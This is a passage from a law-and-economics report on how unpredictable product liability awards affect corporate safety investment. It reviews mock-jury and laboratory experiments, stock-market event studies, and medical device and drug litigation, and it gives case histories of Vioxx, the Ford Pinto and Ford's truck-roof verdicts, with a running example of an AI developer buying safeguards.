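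Discussion had a different effect on juries that rated how severely to punish the company. It raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones, so the ratings for worse and milder conduct ended up further apart. That would strengthen the safety signal if payments followed the ratings.

Jurors have no reference point of their own, so they are also open to suggestion. In *Time is Money*, an online experiment with 732 people who watched a videotaped case, verdicts were larger when the plaintiff's lawyer asked for a large lump sum. Reaching a similar total by putting a price on each day of suffering did not change the size of the award. Sunstein and colleagues also cite an experiment in which mock jurors gave more to a plaintiff from their own community. Buying more safeguards can lower either of these costs for a company only by preventing the accident.

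### Showing jurors what other juries awarded

If jurors lack a reference point, courts could give them one. Saks and colleagues tested this in 1997 with awards for pain and suffering. They told some mock jurors the average award for similar injuries, others the range that contained 80 percent of awards, others both, and others four example awards. According to Bavli and Mozer's *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering* (2019), the range, the combination and the examples all made awards less varied, with little or no change in their size. A cap on damages worked less well and sometimes made awards both larger and more varied. Some jurors may have taken the cap as a hint about what such a case was worth.

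Bavli and Mozer ran two much larger experiments, with 5,458 and 2,521 people whom they recruited online and paid 20 to 30 cents each. Some participants set punitive damages for a car maker that had hidden an airbag defect. Others set damages for the pain and suffering of a woman who developed terminal cancer after a company dumped waste into a river. A control group received no guidance, and everyone else learned what juries had awarded in similar cases, as an average, a range or a list of five awards.

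Guidance reduced the share of very large awards. Without it, 13 of 249 participants, or 5.2 percent, set punitive damages at $50 million or more. Among participants whose guidance was a set of earlier awards typical of what people chose without guidance, 14 of 1,257 did, or 1.1 percent. The median was $1 million in both groups.

A company's incentives depend more on the average punitive award than on the median, and the average fell with guidance. Even if each of those enormous awards is counted as $50 million, they add $2.6 million to the average without guidance and less than $0.6 million with it. Guidance would therefore weaken deterrence, as remittitur does, though probably by less than these figures suggest, because judges already cut many extreme awards.

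Bavli and Mozer conclude that guidance makes awards more accurate. They measure error by squaring each award's distance from the median that participants chose without guidance, so a few very large awards account for most of the error. This is a reasonable test of consistency, but awards can become more consistent by this measure while deterring less.

The choice of earlier cases also affects new awards. Participants set lower punitive awards when Bavli and Mozer showed them earlier ones that averaged $100,000 instead of $1 million, and they set higher awards when the researchers tripled the earlier awards in the second experiment. A list of punitive awards ranging from $10,000 to $10 million widened the gap between the upper and lower quarters of the new awards, while narrower lists reduced that gap in every version of the second experiment. Guidance therefore works best for familiar injuries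 on which earlier juries largely agreed.

Neither experiment varied how careful the defendant had been, so neither shows whether guided jurors would distinguish better between careful and careless companies. The 1997 Texas study gives some reason to think they would. Its participants judged one case alone before they saw the other nine, and people who could compare cases treated serious ones as more serious and mild ones as milder. Telling jurors the facts of earlier cases as well as the amounts might therefore strengthen the safety signal.

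Sunstein and colleagues suggest another remedy, in which jurors only rate how much punishment a company deserves and the court converts the rating into dollars with a fixed formula. In their data, this more than halved the typical error in estimating what the whole group of participants would have awarded. But they fitted the formula to median awards, which are lower than the averages, so using it would probably lower average payments too.

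### Choosing a precaution for real money

Economists have tested the other half of the theory, how people respond to legal risk, through experiments in which participants can earn more by being careless but may cost someone else money. *Relative performance of liability rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2014) compared strict liability, negligence and no liability for a firm that can invest in safety to make an environmental accident less likely. The authorities can't see how much the firm invests, and victims can't always collect full compensation.

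In a 2012 version of the study, Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart report that strict liability and negligence worked equally well and that both produced more safety than no liability, as the theory predicts. But participants who faced no liability took far more care than predicted, so liability increased safety much less than the theory implies.

The firm's ability to compensate victims did not affect its investment in safety. Angelova and colleagues had predicted this result for their setting. It is also consistent with the models of judgment-proof companies, in which a company with limited assets still takes a precaution if it would lose enough by not taking it.

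Jacob, Lambert and Garcia (2022), in *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, did find that insolvency led participants to invest too little in reducing harm, as those models predict. In their laboratory experiment, two firms together cause a harm and can each invest to make it smaller, but may be unable to pay their share of the damages. Which of two rules for dividing the damages worked better depended on the firms' relative solvency.

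People sometimes take care even when they face no liability, which suggests that they dislike harming strangers, and the law may reinforce that feeling. In an experiment reported in *Laws and Norms*, by Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, participants could gain from actions that might cause losses to strangers. Some faced no law, some strict liability, and some a negligence rule that required payment only when the action did more harm than good. Enforcement was either perfect or too weak to make harmful actions unprofitable. Liability rules strengthened participants' concern for others, and strict liability appeared to do so more than negligence. The models in the earlier sections leave out concern for others, since the companies in them respond only to what they expect to pay.

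Two experiments from 2012 come closer to testing unpredictability itself, although both concern punishment for offences rather than compensation for accidents. Rizzolli and Stanca let participants steal from one another and varied how often the "court" punished the innocent or acquitted the guilty. In the simplest model, the two errors weaken deterrence equally. In the experiment, both weakened it, but punishing the innocent weakened it more. If companies respond the same way, verdicts against careful developers would reduce safety investment more than equally frequent verdicts in favour of careless ones.

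In DeAngelo and Charness's game about speeding, participants sped less often when the expected penalty rose, and also when they were unsure which enforcement regime applied to them. The second result fits a model in which people dislike uncertainty.

None of these experiments varied how widely the possible standards of care were spread. So they did not test the most distinctive prediction of Calfee and Craswell's model, that a little uncertainty about the standard makes companies too careful and a lot makes them too careless.

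### Students and companies

Participants in such experiments are usually students playing for small sums, and their concern for strangers may be a poor guide to how a company behaves. In the running example, a developer that treated half of its victims' losses as its own would spend $16.1 million on safeguards with no liability at all. Error-free strict liability would then add $6.9 million, compared with $23.0 million for a developer that cared only about its own costs. Students in these experiments decide alone whether to harm someone, but in a company the engineer who worries about users may not control the budget, and the company may lose ground to competitors if it delays. Liability could therefore matter more to a company than to participants in the laboratory.

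Participants generally can't lose more than they have earned in an experiment, so experimenters can't reproduce a 1 percent chance of a ruinous loss. Much of the disagreement about unpredictable liability concerns such losses. Inability to pay is easier to reproduce, because a participant with a small balance really can't pay a large judgment. This makes the result of Jacob and colleagues one of the more useful ones for companies.

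The students' dislike of uncertainty in the speeding game is harder to generalize to companies, because a company's lawyers can replace some of a manager's vague fear with an estimate of the odds. But managers who could lose their jobs over one verdict may still react much as the students did.

Participants in these experiments can usually lower their expected penalty only by behaving better. A company can also lower it by settling cheaply or moving its assets out of reach, neither of which makes an accident less likely.

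## Statistical studies of drug, medical device and car makers

Car, drug and device makers have faced verdicts large enough to threaten their survival, whereas participants in laboratory experiments can lose only a few dollars. Economists have compared these companies' legal troubles with their share prices, research spending, patents and new products. The ideal study of unpredictability would compare two groups of companies that pay the same amount on average, one in predictable sums and the other in unpredictable ones, but none of the studies below does this. Most measure the effect of liability as a whole and do not separate the effect of unpredictability from that of a higher average cost.

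### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news moved a company's share price. The researcher first works out how the shares normally move with the market. Suppose a car maker's shares usually move 1.2 percent when the market moves 1 percent. If the market rises 1 percent on the day of a verdict but the shares fall 0.8 percent, they have done 2 percentage points worse than expected. This difference is called the abnormal return. For a company worth $30 billion, it is a loss of $600 million.

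The method measures investors' surprise, so the reaction to a verdict is a better measure of how unpredictable courts are than of how strongly they encourage safety. In the running example, investors who learn of an accident expect the developer to pay $200 million. If courts always award that amount, the company loses $200 million in value on the day of the accident and nothing on the day of the verdict. If courts award either $400 million or nothing, with equal probability, it loses $200 million on the day of the accident and then gains or loses $200 million on the day of the verdict. A risk-neutral developer that can pay either award buys the same safeguards in both cases.

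### Verdicts for and against car makers

Garber and Adams (1998), in *Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts*, studied personal injury trials over allegedly defective cars and light trucks between 1985 and 1996. No complete list of such trials exists, so they relied mainly on a newsletter for lawyers and added verdicts from plaintiffs' lawyers, a California publication and newspapers. They estimated each company's normal share movements from the 120 trading days before the verdict, then measured the abnormal return over the next two trading days.

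| Verdict | Number | Average abnormal return | Average change in company value | Standard deviation of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a US car maker | 64 | +0.10% | +$25 million | $558 million |
| For a US car maker | 116 | −0.23% | −$48 million | $541 million |

*Results from Garber and Adams, in 1996 dollars.*

On average, the shares rose slightly after defeats and fell slightly after victories, the opposite of what one would expect. Both average changes were tiny compared with the shares' usual movements, and allowing investors a third or fourth day to react did not change the conclusion.

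But the study could have missed a substantial effect. With 64 verdicts and a standard deviation of $558 million, the margin of error on the average change is about $137 million either way. The data are therefore compatible with an average loss of about $110 million, or eight times the average award of $13.4 million. A researcher would need roughly 7,000 verdicts to clearly distinguish a loss equal to the average award from random variation.

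Large awards at first seemed to greatly reduce a company's value. Garber and Adams found that, for awards between about $25 million and $75 million, each extra $1 million was associated with an extra loss in value of about $20 million. A loss that much larger than the award is conceivable because one verdict can raise the cost of settling dozens of similar claims and encourage other injured people to sue.

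However, the pattern came almost entirely from the four awards above $50 million. Shares fell sharply after three of them and rose after the largest. Award size and whether the company had already warned investors about similar lawsuits together explained 24 percent of the variation in share-price reactions in the full sample, but only 4 percent without the five largest awards. Some other results make little sense, such as an estimate that shareholders lost over a third of a billion dollars less when an award of a given size included punitive damages.

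Garber and Adams also tested whether verdicts reduced sales, using 61 verdicts against US and foreign car makers. They predicted each model's sales for the month after the verdict from its sales the month before and the change in the company's total sales of cars or trucks. Actual sales were about 2 percent below the prediction on average, but the individual errors had a standard deviation of 23 percent. A second forecasting method gave a shortfall of about 1 percent. Neither result is distinguishable from zero. Buyers may seldom hear of these verdicts, or may think that a verdict is weak evidence of whether a car is safe.

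### Why the shares barely moved

One explanation is that investors had already priced in the verdicts. If they expect a 75 percent chance of a $5 million award, they subtract $3.75 million from the company's value before the verdict, and an award of $1 million is good news. Share prices can therefore reflect the cost of liability accurately even if they don't move on the day of a verdict.

Pricing in verdicts beforehand can't easily explain the whole result, because investors would have had to foresee both defeats and victories, and cases that reach trial are usually hard to predict. But an uncertain $13 million trial hardly matters to a company worth billions. Garber and Adams add that a verdict leaves much unsettled, because the company may still get it reduced or reversed.

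The other explanation is that verdicts carry little information about the product. In a comment on Garber and Adams, the economist Daniel Rubinfeld argued that settlement removes the predictable cases, so the remaining verdicts depend on chance factors such as who sits on the jury. He concluded that jury verdicts have a limited ability to deter bad conduct. But he warned that the flat share prices do not show that product liability has no deterrent effect. Even if a single verdict is close to random, a careful company can still win more cases and settle for less over hundreds of claims.

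The two explanations have opposite implications for safety, but share prices on the day of the verdict would be flat under either one. The safety signal may be strong if investors can predict what a company will pay from the quality of its products, and weak if verdicts are random. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to compare what careful and careless car makers pay, which neither share prices nor sales show.

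Managers may also see liability differently from investors. Garber and Adams suspect that executives overestimate how often notorious verdicts occur and give too much weight to the worst case. They also argue that companies cannot be confident of avoiding major liability even when they take the right amount of care, and that the system therefore penalises good and bad decisions alike. Their data on shares and sales did not test these conjectures about company behaviour.

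### Reactions when a lawsuit begins

Investors often learn more from the start of a lawsuit than from its end. *The Effects of Product Liability Litigation on the Value of Firms* (Prince and Rubin, 2002) found that car and drug makers lost significant value when someone sued them, or when news stories appeared that later led to a suit. The losses were about as large as the highest plausible direct cost of the litigation, so they may also include some damage to reputation.

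An earlier study, *The Market Response to Product Safety Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch, 1990), found similar results in 29 product liability lawsuits that the Wall Street Journal reported between 1970 and 1985. Share prices fell more when a case involved bodily injury or a court decision, and when newspaper coverage was long or was the first report of the problem. The sample probably exaggerates how much an ordinary lawsuit affects share prices, because a national newspaper reports the suits that its editors expect to matter.

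Prince and Rubin's evidence on cars came from only 15 filings and 29 other events between 1973 and 1995. In *Using the Event Study Methodology to Measure the Social Costs of Litigation*, Govindaraj, Lee and Tinkelman (2007) re-examined those data and collected 144 filings and 465 other events for six large car makers between 1985 and 2000. They found that investors generally did not react significantly, except to the most extreme and infrequent events. They suggest that event studies may be useful only when a surprising lawsuit threatens to cost far more than the company has set aside for legal claims.

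The larger sample is the better guide to a typical lawsuit, but typical lawsuits may be a poor basis for estimating expected liability. In another comment on Garber and Adams, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that most product scares do a company little harm, and that the very few that destroy the company account for most of the expected cost.

Suppose 99 product defects in 100 cost the manufacturer $10 million each and the other costs $4 billion. The expected cost of a new defect is about $50 million, so investors should take that much off the company's value when they first hear of it. In 99 cases out of 100, they will later add $40 million back. A researcher who studied 30 such defects would have a 74 percent chance of finding no $4 billion defect, and might then conclude that investors had overreacted fivefold.

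Peltzman had seen this happen in his own work. In 1985, he and Gregg Jarrell calculated that the maker of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, had lost far more in market value than the recall cost it over the following decade. Soon afterwards, a mass lawsuit bankrupted the company.

A disaster of this kind is usually no longer possible by the time an ordinary case reaches a verdict. That would explain why share prices react to some early news but hardly at all to verdicts. It also means that, if precautions matter mainly because they prevent disasters, a study of ordinary cases can miss most of the safety signal.

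Peltzman also describes a study by Karpoff and Lott of the attempt by Republicans in Congress, after the 1994 elections, to limit damages. Share prices hardly moved as the attempt's chances of success changed, except at a few companies with large cases pending. If extreme awards were a large expected cost for most companies, their share prices should have risen when a limit became more likely. The result doesn't isolate the effect of unpredictability, because the proposed limits would have reduced both the average payment and the variation in payments.

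A lawsuit can also affect a company's competitors. Prince and Rubin found that drug makers gained value when a rival was sued, while car makers lost value. Govindaraj and colleagues found that Japanese car makers lost value when a US car maker was sued, but US car makers gained value when a Japanese one was sued. The researchers caution that these samples were small. If customers move to rivals after a lawsuit, a company has an extra reason to avoid being sued. If investors expect similar claims against the whole industry, part of the cost of one company's carelessness falls on competitors that did nothing wrong.

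### Liability costs and research spending

Research spending is a closer measure of safety investment than share prices are, although companies also do research for reasons unrelated to safety. In the best-known study, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large US manufacturers in the 1980s and found that those with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research relative to their sales. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, read this as evidence that liability on average promotes innovation, because companies look for ways to make their products safer.

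In a 2012 review, Viscusi put more weight on the effects of very high liability costs. Research spending rose with liability costs when they were low or moderate, but fell when they were very high relative to sales. Moderate costs give a company a reason to redesign a product, but very high costs may make it cheaper to stop selling the product or never develop it.

A serious weakness of the comparison is that research may raise liability costs, just as liability costs may raise research. Viscusi reports that industries with high rates of patenting or technological change also have high liability costs, and he suspects that courts dislike new kinds of risk. If so, a company that spends heavily on research would pay more for insurance because its products are new. He acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to separate.

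The study does not separate unpredictability from average cost either. Insurers charge extra for unpredictable claims, so a company with frequent small claims could pay the same premium as one with a remote chance of a huge claim.

Viscusi nevertheless blames unpredictability for much of the system's failure to improve safety. He argues that companies can't tell which safety measures are worth buying if they can't predict their liability costs. His evidence is insurers' erratic losses. In the 1980s, the ratio of insurers' losses to premiums was higher and more variable for bodily injury than for property damage. Before a wave of state laws limited awards, the ratio for general liability insurance exceeded 1. From 1986, it settled at around 0.8.

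These figures show that liability costs were hard to forecast, but not that companies chose the wrong safeguards as a result. In the models, variation in liability costs that is unrelated to a company's level of care does not change its decisions if it is solvent and risk-neutral. A more direct test would compare industries whose liability costs are similar on average but vary by different amounts, to see whether those with steadier costs spent more on safety research.

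In a 2017 study, Galasso and Luo compared states that limited doctors' malpractice liability with states that did not. They found that medical device patenting fell significantly in the states with limits. They argue that doctors who fear lawsuits choose devices that make injuries less likely, so reducing that fear also reduces demand for such devices.

This result counts against the claim that less liability always means more innovation. But limits on malpractice awards reduce both the average award and the variation in awards, and the lower average alone could have caused the fall in patents.

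### Suppliers that stopped selling to implant makers

Galasso and Luo found the opposite effect when lawsuits targeted material suppliers instead of the companies that designed the product. In 1990, Vitek, the leading US maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its implants began to break up inside patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from these sales. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

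DuPont stopped supplying makers of permanent implants, and other suppliers also became wary of them. In a survey for the device industry, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as the main reason. Many of the suppliers that stayed required customers to promise to cover the suppliers' legal costs and to prove that they could afford to.

Galasso and Luo used this shock to estimate the effect of liability on innovation. They compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, excluding jaw and breast implants because they had separate problems. Implant patenting fell 36 percent relative to patenting of other devices after 1990. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. The suppliers' research on polymers did not slow, because implants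 were a small part of their business.

Congress protected material suppliers from most such claims in 1998, and implant patenting recovered gradually four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. They did not estimate how many injuries those devices might have caused, so the figure does not measure the net loss.

The study gives strong evidence that liability can drive companies out of a market, but it doesn't show that unpredictability was the cause. Galasso and Luo note that suppliers' average costs, the variability of those costs and suppliers' own ignorance of the odds probably all rose at once, and they say they are agnostic about which mattered. The rise in average costs alone could explain the decision to leave, because even without a jury award, $40 million in legal fees is thousands of times what DuPont had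 earned from jaw implants.

DuPont also could not have saved much of that money by being more careful, since Vitek designed the implants. The only sure way for a supplier to reduce its liability was to stop selling. Galasso and Luo think something similar could happen in artificial intelligence and robotics, where large companies may supply general-purpose products to many small firms that would go bankrupt if someone sued them.

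### Device makers during and after lawsuits

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020, matching federal mass lawsuits against the companies to their applications to sell new devices. Sixteen of the companies faced such lawsuits, with more than 215,000 individual claims in total. The claims involved only 28 of about 2,100 types of device.

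For types of device that ever led to litigation, a company had a 37 percent chance of applying to sell a new one in a year without active litigation. That chance fell by about 40 percent, to roughly 22 percent, during a mass lawsuit, which typically lasted about seven years. Competitors selling the same type of device also cut back, by about half as much. Neither group cut back on other types of device, and new products returned to their earlier rate from about the second year after the lawsuit ended.

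The companies kept doing research during the lawsuits. Their patenting did not decline, and a larger share of the patents concerned safety. New devices also appeared to become safer. A smaller proportion of problem reports involved injury or death for devices introduced during a lawsuit, and the proportion was lower still for devices introduced afterwards. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so they could not calculate injury rates.

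Two of the results fit the idea that companies wait for uncertainty to clear. First, the number of new products did not recover until the litigation had ended, however long it lasted, so the delay was not simply the time engineers needed to develop something safer. Second, companies that eventually won slowed down almost as much as companies that lost, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. That comparison covers only a minority of the mass lawsuits, however, since about 21 percent ended in a win for the company and 8 percent in a loss.

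But companies may also wait because plaintiffs can use a redesign made during a lawsuit as evidence that the old design was defective. Courts restrict this kind of evidence, but lawyers still advise caution, and people in the industry told Galasso and Luo that it was a real concern. If courts treated a redesign as an admission of fault, companies would delay even if rulings were perfectly predictable. Lawsuits also take up managers' time and the company's money until they end. The study can't separate these explanations, though it comes closer than the others to measuring the effect of an unresolved case.

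If companies have safer designs ready but hold them back during a long lawsuit, patients keep receiving the older device, so the lawsuit can reduce safety even as it encourages research. A faster decision would help whether uncertainty or legal advice caused the delay, and Galasso and Luo suggest that courts could limit how long these proceedings last.

Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some manufacturers report problems to an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million reports. The researchers also found that problems in the public database made a lawsuit more likely, but problems in the unpublished one did not. A company's expected liability therefore depended both on how many injuries its devices caused and on whether lawyers could find out about them.

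In 2008, the Supreme Court barred many state-law claims against devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Lawsuits over those devices then fell compared with lawsuits over other high-risk devices. Galasso and Luo used the ruling and the hidden reports in separate tests of whether lawsuits caused companies to introduce fewer devices. The estimated decline was larger in both tests than in their main results. The ruling and the hidden reports both changed how likely a lawsuit was, which affects the average cost of liability as well as its spread.

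Economists disagree about whether shielding regulated products in this way is wise. Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2009) conclude in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* that shielding them could raise economic efficiency, because the regulator already requires a certain level of safety. That argument is weaker where a regulator relies on the manufacturer for its information.

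### State laws and national drug companies

US states have passed many laws that cap damages, so researchers can compare states with and without caps. Caps on punitive damages are especially relevant here because they remove some of the least predictable awards. *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2014) compared states with and without these caps, using insurance records from 1997 to 2007. It measured how many drugs doctors prescribed but did not measure how many side effects patients suffered.

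States without caps, where drug companies faced more liability, had 2.3 percent more prescriptions per doctor visit than states with caps. The difference depended on how much liability doctors faced. More liability for drug companies went with 5.2 percent fewer prescriptions where state law limited malpractice awards against doctors, and 7.4 percent more where it did not. These figures compare simple averages, but Helland and colleagues found a similar pattern after adjusting for other differences.

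They attribute the increase to how plaintiffs divide their claims between drug companies and doctors. A patient who suffers a side effect can blame the company for an inadequate warning or the doctor for prescribing the drug. If the company may have to pay punitive damages, the patient's lawyer may pursue the doctor less aggressively in return for helpful testimony. The doctor then has less to fear from prescribing a risky drug.

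The drug company hardly responds to one state's law, because it sells the same drug with the same warnings everywhere. An AI developer that offers one model nationwide would be in the same position. In the running example, if a state with 5 percent of the developer's accidents doubled its awards, the average payment across the country would rise from $200 million to $210 million, and spending on safeguards would rise only from $23.0 million to $23.5 million.

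Comparisons between states can show how doctors and other local businesses react to liability, but they are poorly suited to measuring its effect on a national manufacturer's safety investment. If every state tightened its law and the manufacturer responded by making a safer product, the benefit would appear in all the states at once, and a comparison between them would not detect it.

The same limitation applies to the conclusion in Viscusi's review that cutting liability makes people safer. He cites a study by Rubin and Shepherd of accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, excluding those involving motor vehicles. Such deaths fell in states that capped damages for pain and suffering or limited product liability, relative to other states. Rubin and Shepherd estimated that all the reforms they studied together prevented 24,000 deaths.

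The reforms might have reduced deaths, for instance if lower costs made doctors and medicines easier to obtain. But the result is weak evidence of whether manufacturers took more or less care, since their products were mostly the same in every state. Like the caps that Helland and colleagues studied, the reforms also lowered the average award as well as the spread of awards, so the change in deaths can't be attributed to a change in unpredictability.

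### Drug makers and vaccine makers

*Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation* (Garber, 2013), a review for RAND, combined earlier research on drug companies with accounts of several mass lawsuits since 1990. It found no evidence of widespread harm of the kind critics attribute to product liability, such as higher prices, less research and the loss of useful drugs from the market. It also found no evidence that liability has the benefits supporters claim, uncovering hidden dangers and stopping companies from withholding information, on a widespread scale. Garber concluded that nobody can determine whether the benefits of drug liability exceed its costs.

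He was more definite about particular rules, concluding that making companies liable for failing to give safety information to the FDA and doctors tends to discourage such failures. He also concluded that vague standards for punitive damages encourage bad decisions, as do rules that reward companies for issuing long, ineffective warnings. Garber (1993), in *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices*, had already called for explicit standards for the conduct that deserves punitive damages. This judgement directly concerns unpredictability, but it rests on analysis of companies' incentives, not on measurements of what happened when standards became clearer.

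According to Garber, almost all the plausible examples of drugs that became scarce or expensive because of liability date from before 1990. The clearest example is childhood vaccines, which several manufacturers stopped making in the 1970s and 1980s. Peltzman cites Richard Manning's finding that liability costs made up nearly all of the wholesale price of a childhood vaccine. Galasso and Luo think the manufacturers left because vaccines earned them too little to justify the liability. That explanation requires only a high average liability cost, as with the suppliers of implant materials, though fear of a ruinous award may also have contributed to the exits.

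In 1986, Congress created a fund to compensate people injured by childhood vaccines. A tax on each dose pays for it, and injured people must apply to the fund before they can sue the manufacturer. Amy Finkelstein studied this change and two later policies that increased the use of hepatitis B and flu vaccines. Galasso and Luo report that she found the policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. That figure covers all three policies, only one of which concerned liability, and it measures research on new vaccines, not the safety of existing ones.

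The fund replaced an unpredictable cost with a predictable one, but it also lowered what manufacturers paid in court, and the tax doesn't depend on how careful a particular manufacturer is. The law therefore changed the average cost, its spread and its link to each manufacturer's safety all at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of unpredictability. A tax based on the injuries caused by each company's own vaccines could have removed most of the spread while preserving that link. Comparing safety spending before and after such a change would come much closer to isolating the effect.

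## Case histories and interviews from drug and car companies

The history of a single lawsuit can show the order of events, which is usually hard to see in large samples. Court opinions and news reports give the dates of the injury, the verdict, each reduction in the award and any change to the product. If a company changed its product before the verdict, the verdict didn't cause the change, though fear of a verdict may have.

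### Vioxx

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, after a clinical trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it. Almost eleven months later, in the first Vioxx lawsuit to reach a verdict, a Texas jury awarded $253.4 million to Carol Ernst, whose husband had died in 2001 after taking the drug for eight months. Punitive damages made up $229 million of the award, and a state cap reduced the total to about $26 million, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Merck Wins Appellate Reversals in Two Vioxx Cases* (2008).

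In May 2008, an appeal court cancelled the rest of the Ernst award. JURIST's *Vioxx jury awards overturned on appeal in Texas, New Jersey* (2008) reported that the judges accepted that the drug makes clots and heart attacks more likely, but found no proof that a clot from Vioxx had caused this particular heart attack. Two weeks earlier, another Texas appeal court had overturned an award to the family of Leonel Garza, which the cap had already cut from $32 million to $7.75 million (JURIST's *Texas appeals court overturns jury award against Merck in Vioxx case*, 2008). On the day of the Ernst ruling, a New Jersey court reduced a third Vioxx award from $13.9 million to $4.9 million, according to ABA Journal's *From $253M to $0*.

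Rules about proving causation can make a company pay far more or far less than the harm its drug does. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 patients have a heart attack each year, and a drug raises the number to 15. The drug causes a third of its users' heart attacks, but any one victim would probably have had a heart attack without it. If courts require proof that the drug caused a particular victim's heart attack, the company pays for none of the 15. If courts accept the increased risk as proof, it pays for all of them, three times the harm it did. A company deciding how thoroughly to test such a drug has to guess which view courts will take years later.

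By May 2008, juries had sided with Merck 12 times and with plaintiffs five times, according to The Pink Sheet's *Vioxx verdict tossed* (2008). But Merck had already agreed in November 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the outstanding claims. With tens of thousands of claims pending, even a company that wins seven in ten trials faces a very large bill. Fortune's *Merck wins big in Vioxx lawsuits* (2008) suggested that the reversals of verdicts against Merck would make plaintiffs more willing to accept a share of the settlement.

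These verdicts all came after Merck had stopped selling Vioxx, so they could not have protected patients from the drug. Fear of liability may still have contributed to the withdrawal, because selling Vioxx after the clinical trial result would have exposed Merck to much larger claims. But the result also gave doctors, regulators and Merck's own scientists medical reasons to want the drug off the market, and the timing of the withdrawal doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

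### The Ford Pinto

In May 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto's fuel tank burst and caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Early in 1978, a jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, and gave Gray's family about $560,000. The trial judge made Grimshaw choose between accepting $3.5 million in punitive damages and going through a new trial. An appeals court upheld the reduced judgment in 1981, so Ford owed about $6.6 million before interest.

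People often get this figure wrong. Horvitz & Levy corrected a newspaper article's claim that the appeal court had ordered Ford to pay $125 million. *Driven to Safety*, a report that credits lawsuits with making cars safer, contains the same mistake.

In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, the appeal judge (Tamura, 1981) described the evidence in the light most favourable to the plaintiffs, as the law required. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could leak after a rear impact at 21 miles per hour. Improvements costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive, testified that top managers knew about the danger and went ahead to save money.

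Ford had more than two million Pintos on the road by 1977, so the improvements would have cost roughly $31 million. The jury's punitive award was four times that cost, but the reduced award was about a ninth of the cost. Ford would have had to expect around five judgments like Grimshaw's for the savings in liability to cover the improvements.

In the popular version of the story, Ford did this calculation itself, but the famous memo compared the costs and benefits to society of a proposed federal safety rule. It was not about Pintos or rear-end crashes, and it didn't estimate what Ford would have to pay victims. *Pinto Madness*, published in Mother Jones in 1977, reported that Ford had delayed the improvements for eight years because an internal cost-benefit analysis, which put a dollar value on human life, found them unprofitable. The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this account in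 a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, which Overlawyered, a blog critical of litigation, recommends as the best source on the case.

The memo is therefore not evidence that Ford weighed safety spending against expected liability, as companies do in the economic models. Copp's testimony is better evidence that managers rejected cheap improvements to save money, but it does not show whether they considered lawsuits.

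On 9 June 1978, about four months after the verdict, Ford agreed to recall 1.5 million Pintos and 30,000 of the similar Mercury Bobcats. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, attributes the recall to a federal investigation, its own petition to the regulator, the Mother Jones article and publicity about the verdict. New Pintos were already safer because a federal rule on rear impacts had taken effect with the 1977 models. The verdict may have sped up the repair of older cars, but it came during an investigation that could have forced a recall anyway.

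### The Ford truck-roof cases

Two Georgia juries returned far larger verdicts over the roofs of Ford's Super Duty pickup trucks. Melvin and Voncile Hill died in April 2014 when their 2002 truck rolled over. In August 2022, a jury awarded their children $24 million in compensation and $1.7 billion in punitive damages. The jury blamed Ford for 70 percent of the harm and a repair chain for the rest, so the judgment against Ford was $1.717 billion.

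The judge had ordered that jury to accept, rather than decide for itself, that the roofs were dangerously weak and that Ford knew it. The order was a penalty, because an earlier trial had ended in 2018 after Ford's lawyer asked an expert a question that the judge had forbidden. In *Ford Motor Company v. Hill*, the appeal judge, Miller (2024), agreed that Ford had broken the rule but held that the penalty went too far, and "reluctantly" cancelled the verdict. Both the award and its cancellation therefore depended heavily on what one lawyer did at trial, long after Ford's engineers had designed the roof.

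Debra and Herman Mills died in a similar crash three days after the Hill verdict. In February 2025, a jury awarded their family $30.5 million in compensation and $2.5 billion in punitive damages, according to *Auto Products / Wrongful Death*, a page by Butler Prather, the law firm that represented both families. Ford replied that other juries had found the same roofs not defective, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ford hit with record $2.5B verdict in Georgia truck rollover suit*.

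Ford settled both cases in September 2025 on secret terms. The plaintiffs had claimed that stronger roofs would have cost $100 per truck, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Ford settles billion dollar Georgia lawsuits over fatal wrecks* (2025). Ford sold 5.2 million of these trucks, so by the plaintiffs' figure it saved about $520 million. The two verdicts came to about eight times that. But Butler Prather says there were nearly 300 lawsuits and claims over the roofs, and Ford apparently settled most of them. If those were all the claims Ford ever faced, stronger roofs would have made financial sense only if it expected to pay more than about $1.7 million per claim.

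Because the settlements are secret, no outsider can check whether it did. Managers at other manufacturers can read about a $2.5 billion verdict but can't find out what Ford paid, so they may greatly overestimate or underestimate their own exposure.

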